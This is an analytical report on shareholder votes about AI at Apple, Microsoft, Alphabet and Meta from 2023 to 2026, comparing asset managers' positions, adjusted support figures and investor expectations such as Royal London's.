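Twelve of the 15 proposals in the Morningstar study were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The others were at Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and the restaurant chain Chipotle. Average adjusted support, which excludes insiders' votes, was 30%, compared with 16% for 400 other environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. With insiders' votes included, average support for the AI proposals was about 20%.

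The comparison may overstate support for AI proposals, because the 400 proposals include many that almost nobody supported. Among proposals that won at least 30% of outside votes, AI proposals averaged 44% and the rest 39%. A few popular proposals can also move an average of only fifteen, and the four most popular covered two subjects, misinformation and targeted advertising, at two companies.

The difference between managers is much larger. Stewart and Meng found that 20 US managers supported 30% of the AI proposals on average, while 15 European managers supported 77%. The gap may be even wider, because most of the US managers had not yet published their votes on the four latest proposals, three of which were unpopular. Their average is therefore based mainly on the earlier proposals.

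| Investor | Supported | Voted on |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz Global Investors (Germany) | 15 | 15 |
| Aberdeen (UK) | 12 | 15 |
| Legal and General (UK) | 11 | 15 |
| Norges Bank Investment Management (Norway) | 9 | 15 |
| MFS (US) | 9 | 11 |
| Fidelity (US) | 8 | 10 |
| BlackRock (US) | 1 | 15 |
| State Street (US) | 0 | 15 |
| Vanguard (US) | 0 | 15 |

The US managers MFS and Fidelity supported a larger share of the proposals than L&G did, so nationality does not explain all of the differences. The lowest support came mainly from the largest US managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run very large index funds and are among the biggest shareholders in nearly every large US company, so a proposal they all oppose has little chance of passing.

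### The case for deferring to boards

BlackRock explained its votes with a few stock sentences. It usually said the company already disclosed enough or had suitable policies. In other cases it said a request was unclear, too prescriptive, unduly constraining or "not in the purview of shareholders", without specifying which applied. It made one exception, supporting a proposal for an independent assessment of how Alphabet's targeted advertising affects human rights, which it thought might speed up the company's progress. It opposed a nearly identical proposal at Meta, saying Meta already disclosed enough.

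Northern Trust, a US asset manager that supported several of the proposals, made the general argument more clearly when discussing a proposal on automation at Chipotle. It believes a company's managers and elected directors are in most cases "best positioned to make corporate decisions" on such questions. They know the business, and the law makes them responsible for it. Schroders, a British asset manager, worried that reports on AI at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery could force the companies to reveal commercially sensitive information.

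These are good reasons for shareholders not to decide which models a company releases, but weaker reasons to oppose these proposals. Thirteen of the 15 asked a company only to publish a report or an assessment, and most of the requests let the company leave out confidential material. Shareholders who leave decisions to the board still need information to judge whether it is deciding well. Investors can reasonably reject a report that would repeat what a company already publishes, but they have to show that it would. Aberdeen did so at Microsoft in 2024, when it opposed the misinformation proposal and pointed to a new company report that included an outside assessment of one of Microsoft's safeguards.

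Stewart and Meng said they found no manager who argued that AI did not matter financially, although Schroders came close when it said it saw no material near-term risk to Chipotle's workers. The managers disagreed mainly about whether companies were already doing enough.

By early 2026 some investors had written AI into their voting policies, but the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action still called them "first movers" in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Amy Browne, director of stewardship at the British manager CCLA, described investor stewardship more broadly as "less vocal, more cautious and less ambitious overall" in Investment Week's *CCLA's Amy Browne on getting creative with stewardship amid the backlash* (2026).

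### Royal London's 2026 expectations

Some British managers have nevertheless become more demanding. *Responsible AI*, a paper by Aberdeen (abrdn), argues that investors cannot rely on regulation to make AI responsible, because regulation struggles to keep up with the technology. In June 2026 Royal London published 15 expectations for companies that develop AI and nine for companies that use it.

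Eight of the 15 expectations in Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations* (2026) concern the environment, and they are unusually specific. The document asks developers for a credible path to net zero emissions from their electricity by 2040. It also asks them to match all the power their AI uses with carbon-free energy hour by hour. This is stricter than annual matching, which allows a company to offset fossil power used at night with solar power bought for the day.

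The other seven cover ethics and governance. L&G would accept a single named board member, but Royal London wants a dedicated ethics or risk committee, with an executive accountable for high-risk systems. It asks for a document for each AI product setting out its main risks, its limits and the uses it is not meant for. It also wants developers to write acceptable-use rules into their contracts and enforce them, which is directly relevant to the disputes over how governments use Microsoft's and Google's products. After a serious controversy, it expects a company to explain what happened, who may be affected and what the company has changed.

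Charles Stott, an analyst at Royal London, sees a key risk in companies whose AI principles "exist on paper" without the oversight to make them work. Royal London therefore asks for evidence that companies follow recognised standards in practice, including the EU's AI Act. But like L&G in 2023, it attaches no voting penalty to any single one of its 15 expectations. None of the 15 mentions dangerous capabilities in advanced models or the loss of human control over those models.

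## Votes on AI proposals at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

No shareholder proposal on AI has passed at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. Nearly all the proposals asked for a report, and the boards usually replied that their companies already manage the risk and disclose enough.

### Apple

The AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the largest federation of US labour unions, filed the AI transparency proposal that Legal and General backed at Apple in February 2024. The funds' main concern was AI's effect on workers, according to Goldman (2024) in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*. Before the meeting, the SEC ruled that Apple could not keep the subject off the ballot.

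No later AI proposal at Apple has come close to this one's 37.5%. UAO Research (2026) reports that support for AI proposals at Apple and several other companies in 2025 ranged from single digits to the low teens. None of the five items on Apple's February 2026 ballot was about AI, according to AppleInsider's *Unsurprisingly, Apple's board gets what it wants in 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Shareholders rejected the only outside proposal, which asked for an audit of Apple's operations in China.

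### Microsoft

Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led the first campaign on AI misinformation. At Microsoft's meeting on 7 December 2023, the firm proposed that the company report on the risks of misinformation spread or generated with AI. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented the proposal and accused the company of releasing the technology "without the appropriate guardrails". The proposal won 21% of the vote. Shareholders rejected a new version in December 2024, along with a proposal on how Microsoft sources data for AI.

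In December 2025, a shareholder proposal on Microsoft's use of data in AI got 13.4% of the vote, according to the final results from Microsoft (2025). Another, on AI tools for oil and gas producers, got 8.75%. A third, on censorship in generative AI, asked Microsoft to report on the risk that its AI was biased against religious or political views, and got 0.69%.

Two human rights proposals did much better at the same meeting. An individual shareholder asked for a report on Microsoft's data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, and won 27.5%. The other won 26.3%. It asked the board to assess how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, a page in a database run by PRI, a UN-backed investor network. GeekWire counted 58 co-filers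 and reported that the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported the proposal, which it rarely does for a first-time filing. Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. So did JLens, an ADL-affiliated investment adviser, which said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel.

Microsoft had begun to respond before the vote. In September 2025 it found evidence supporting an August report in *The Guardian* about the Israeli military's surveillance, and cut off a military intelligence unit's access to some services. On 5 November, a month before the meeting, it told shareholders about additional human rights checks and a new portal for reviewing uses of its technology, according to Boardroom Alpha (2025).

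*Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026) reported that Microsoft finished its internal review in June 2026 and announced stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies. This is the clearest change at any of the four companies after a vote on AI. But an earlier press report had prompted the review months before shareholders voted, so Microsoft might have made the same change without the proposal, though the vote may have added urgency.

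The filers were not satisfied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that the published summary of the review did not explain Microsoft's methods or say whether the Israeli military had used the surveillance data to choose targets. It also objected that Microsoft set no deadlines for the actions it promised. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, refiled the human rights proposal with 55 other shareholders for the meeting on 8 December 2026. The group holds more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers. In the new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), the shareholders argue that the misuse already found suggests Microsoft's checks are ineffective.

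This time the filers appear to have lost the support of ISS. On 5 December 2026 Targeted News Service carried a statement in which the ADL and JLens welcomed recommendations from both ISS and Glass Lewis to vote against two human rights proposals at Microsoft. A result below 26% would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that shareholders think the company's new checks are good enough, or only that some of them followed ISS.

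### Misinformation and board oversight at Alphabet and Meta

Arjuna took its campaign against AI misinformation to Alphabet and Meta in 2024, and the advocacy group Open MIC co-filed the Meta proposal. The two filers asked Meta's board to publish an annual report on the risks that AI misinformation posed to the company and to public welfare, what Meta would do about the harm, and how it would measure whether its efforts worked. Arjuna's Julia Cedarholm said in ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"* that investors wanted numbers because technology companies had so far offered only "platitudes".

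Meta's board replied that the report was unnecessary, pointing to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety. Alphabet's board cited its risk frameworks, its product policies and its testing of models before launch. Neither board offered the measurements Arjuna wanted. The proposals won 17% of the vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, according to Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. A proposal for an independent assessment of how Alphabet's advertising affects human rights won 19%.

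A 2024 proposal would have made Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI and for ensuring that managers fully implemented the company's AI principles, according to the text on PRI's website. It received 7.4% of the vote. Legal and General opposed it. EdenTree, a British investment manager, supported it because it would write down a duty the committee was already performing, which also suggests that it would have changed little.

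In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee. A Canadian church pension plan, represented by the investor group SHARE, brought a proposal on audit committee oversight to the 2026 meeting, and the board cited the new committee in opposing it. Support for the proposal fell to 3.7%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, considers it the only proposal on the ballot that could be said to have influenced the company. The evidence is thin, because Alphabet may have created the committee for other reasons and the committee met only once in 2025.

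Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, submitted a new proposal on AI misinformation at Alphabet in 2026. The board again said its existing governance dealt with the risk, and the proposal got 9.3% of the vote, about half of what Arjuna's had received two years earlier.

### Data, energy and chatbots

The AI proposals with the most support from outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that got Microsoft to promise to keep printing shareholder proposals. It asked both companies to report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and using AI, including risks to public welfare. Alphabet's board said its AI and data governance frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight. The proposal got 12.3% at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta.

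Adjusted support was about 26% at each company, assuming that everyone voted. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov instead subtracts Mark Zuckerberg's votes from those actually cast and finds that 33% of the remaining votes were in favour. The same method gives about 31% at Alphabet. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives a higher figure, 37.6%, because it excludes all ten-vote shares, including those not held by the two founders.

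Even so, Alphabet and Meta may be able to exclude the data proposal in 2027. Shareholders at both companies voted on it in 2025 and 2026, and a proposal that has come up twice needs 15% to return under Rule 14a-8. The threshold counts founders' votes, so a founder can help to keep a proposal off the next ballot as well as defeat it on this one. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the data proposal can return, but it applies the 15% threshold only after three votes.)

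Founders' votes also distort comparisons between companies. Proposals on how AI and data centres would affect climate goals got 7.4% of the vote at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta, but 18.4% at Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes. Adjusted support was 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta, so outside investors' support was similar at all three companies. The investment firm Trillium led the filing at Alphabet, where the board replied that the company's environmental reports already covered the subject. A separate proposal from Inspire Investing, on the water used to develop AI, got 1.5%.

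At Meta, another proposal asked the board to oversee an assessment of how the company collects people's conversations with AI chatbots to personalize advertising and content. It got 6.6% of the vote, according to Meta's official results (2026). A proposal on human rights due diligence got 4.2%. UAO Research reported that an AI governance proposal at Meta had won about 27%, but that was the result for a proposal to hold an annual vote on executive pay.

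### Government use of Google's cloud and AI

Zevin Asset Management led more than 40 investors in support of Proposal 11 at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company, according to figures in Nolan. They wanted Alphabet to report on gaps in its oversight and recommend ways to reduce the risk of misuse. Their main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

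The coalition wanted to know whether Google could see how governments were using its technology and would intervene if it found misuse. Alphabet had made the question more pressing in 2025 by dropping its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance technology. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, argued that failures could also bring legal and regulatory costs. Azzad Asset Management, another coalition member, feared that Alphabet would struggle to recruit talented people.

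The ADL and JLens urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying its focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel. The proposal requested a report on government customers in general, but its use of Project Nimbus as an example made the objection predictable. Alphabet's board defended the company's disclosures and pointed to its existing privacy protections.

Proposal 11 got 6.0% of all votes, or about 13% after adjustment. The similar proposal at Microsoft had won twice the adjusted share, even though Norway's fund opposed it and supported Alphabet's. Two likely reasons are that ISS backed the Microsoft proposal and that Microsoft had itself found evidence of misuse, while Zevin's coalition was asking about what might happen at Google.

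### The results compared

The adjusted support figures in the table use the founders' 2026 voting power for both years. No insider controls the vote at Apple or Microsoft, so their results need no adjustment.

| Meeting | Subject of proposal | Votes in favour | Adjusted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | AI transparency | 37.5% | 38% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | AI misinformation | 21% | 21% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Countries with human rights concerns | 27.5% | 27% |
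| Microsoft, 2025 | Human rights due diligence | 26.3% | 26% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Data used in AI | 13.4% | 13% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | AI for oil and gas | 8.75% | 9% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 0.69% | 1% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Advertising and human rights | 19% | 40% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | AI misinformation | 18% | 38% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Audit committee oversight of AI | 7.4% | 16% |
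| Alphabet, 2026 | Data used in AI | 12.3% | 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI misinformation | 9.3% | 20% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI and climate goals | 7.4% | 16% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Government use of cloud and AI | 6.0% | 13% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 8% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI and water use | 1.5% | 3% |
| Meta, 2024 | AI misinformation | 17% | 43% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data used in AI | 10.2% | 26% |
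| Meta, 2026 | AI and climate goals | 6.9% | 18% |
| Meta, 2026 | Chatbots and data protection | 6.6% | 17% |
| Meta, 2026 | Human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 11% |

### Why average support fell

Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. It did not adjust these figures for founders' votes.

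Most of the fall in average support in the last year seems to come from a change in the mix of proposals. Proposals that returned in 2026 did about as well as before. The data proposal slipped from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. But two other 2026 proposals had hardly any support: one on Alphabet's water use, and one asking Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers, which got 0.001%. Averaging these two with the eight better-supported AI proposals at the three companies gives exactly the 7.6% that Glass Lewis reports. Without those two, the average would be 9.3%, close to the 2025 figure.

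The earlier fall is harder to explain, partly because Glass Lewis's 2024 average is surprisingly high. Five AI-related proposals from that year, four at Alphabet and Meta and one for an AI committee at Amazon, averaged about 14% support, and none reached 20%. Glass Lewis must have included some much more popular proposals or calculated the average differently. Support for proposals on comparable subjects may therefore have fallen less than its figures show.

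At Alphabet, support fell even among proposals on the same subject. Support for proposals on misinformation and on audit committee oversight roughly halved between 2024 and 2026.

The filers' politics help to explain the lowest results, but not the other differences in support. Conservative proposals about political bias got less than 1% of the vote at both Microsoft and Alphabet. But Arjuna and Vancity both invest with social goals, and Vancity's misinformation proposal got half as much support as Arjuna's proposal. The National Legal and Policy Center is conservative, yet its data proposal got more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta in 2026. Investors seem willing to overlook a filer's politics if they find the request useful.

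Better disclosure might account for part of the decline. Alphabet could cite a new board committee in 2026, which weakened the case for having the audit committee oversee AI. But its board gave much the same answer on misinformation as in 2024. Misinformation may also have seemed more urgent in 2024, when the United States and India held national elections.

*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports figures from the voting services company Broadridge showing that average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects rose to 27.9% in 2026, its highest level in recent years. Investors have therefore not turned against shareholder proposals in general. But the average includes proposals on shareholder rights, which are usually more popular, so it could rise while investors became less willing to support social ones. Norway's fund became more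 selective about sustainability proposals in 2025. BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard cannot have caused much of the decline in support for AI proposals, because they had already opposed nearly all of them. The lost votes probably came from other managers who had been more sympathetic, but it is unclear how many changed their policies and how many thought the later proposals were worse.

### Catastrophic risk

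None of the proposals in the table was about catastrophic risk from AI or the loss of human control over it. The proposals on Alphabet's audit committee came closest, since a committee overseeing all of the company's AI would presumably oversee its most dangerous models. But the 2024 text cited more ordinary problems, such as an unreliable chatbot, children's privacy and the prospect of regulation. The human rights proposals concerned grave harm from governments misusing AI, including for military targeting, rather than from AI escaping human control.

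The low votes are therefore weak evidence of how worried investors are about catastrophic risk. Alphabet or Meta could publish every report shareholders requested without explaining how it would recognise a model too dangerous to release, or who would have the authority to block its release.
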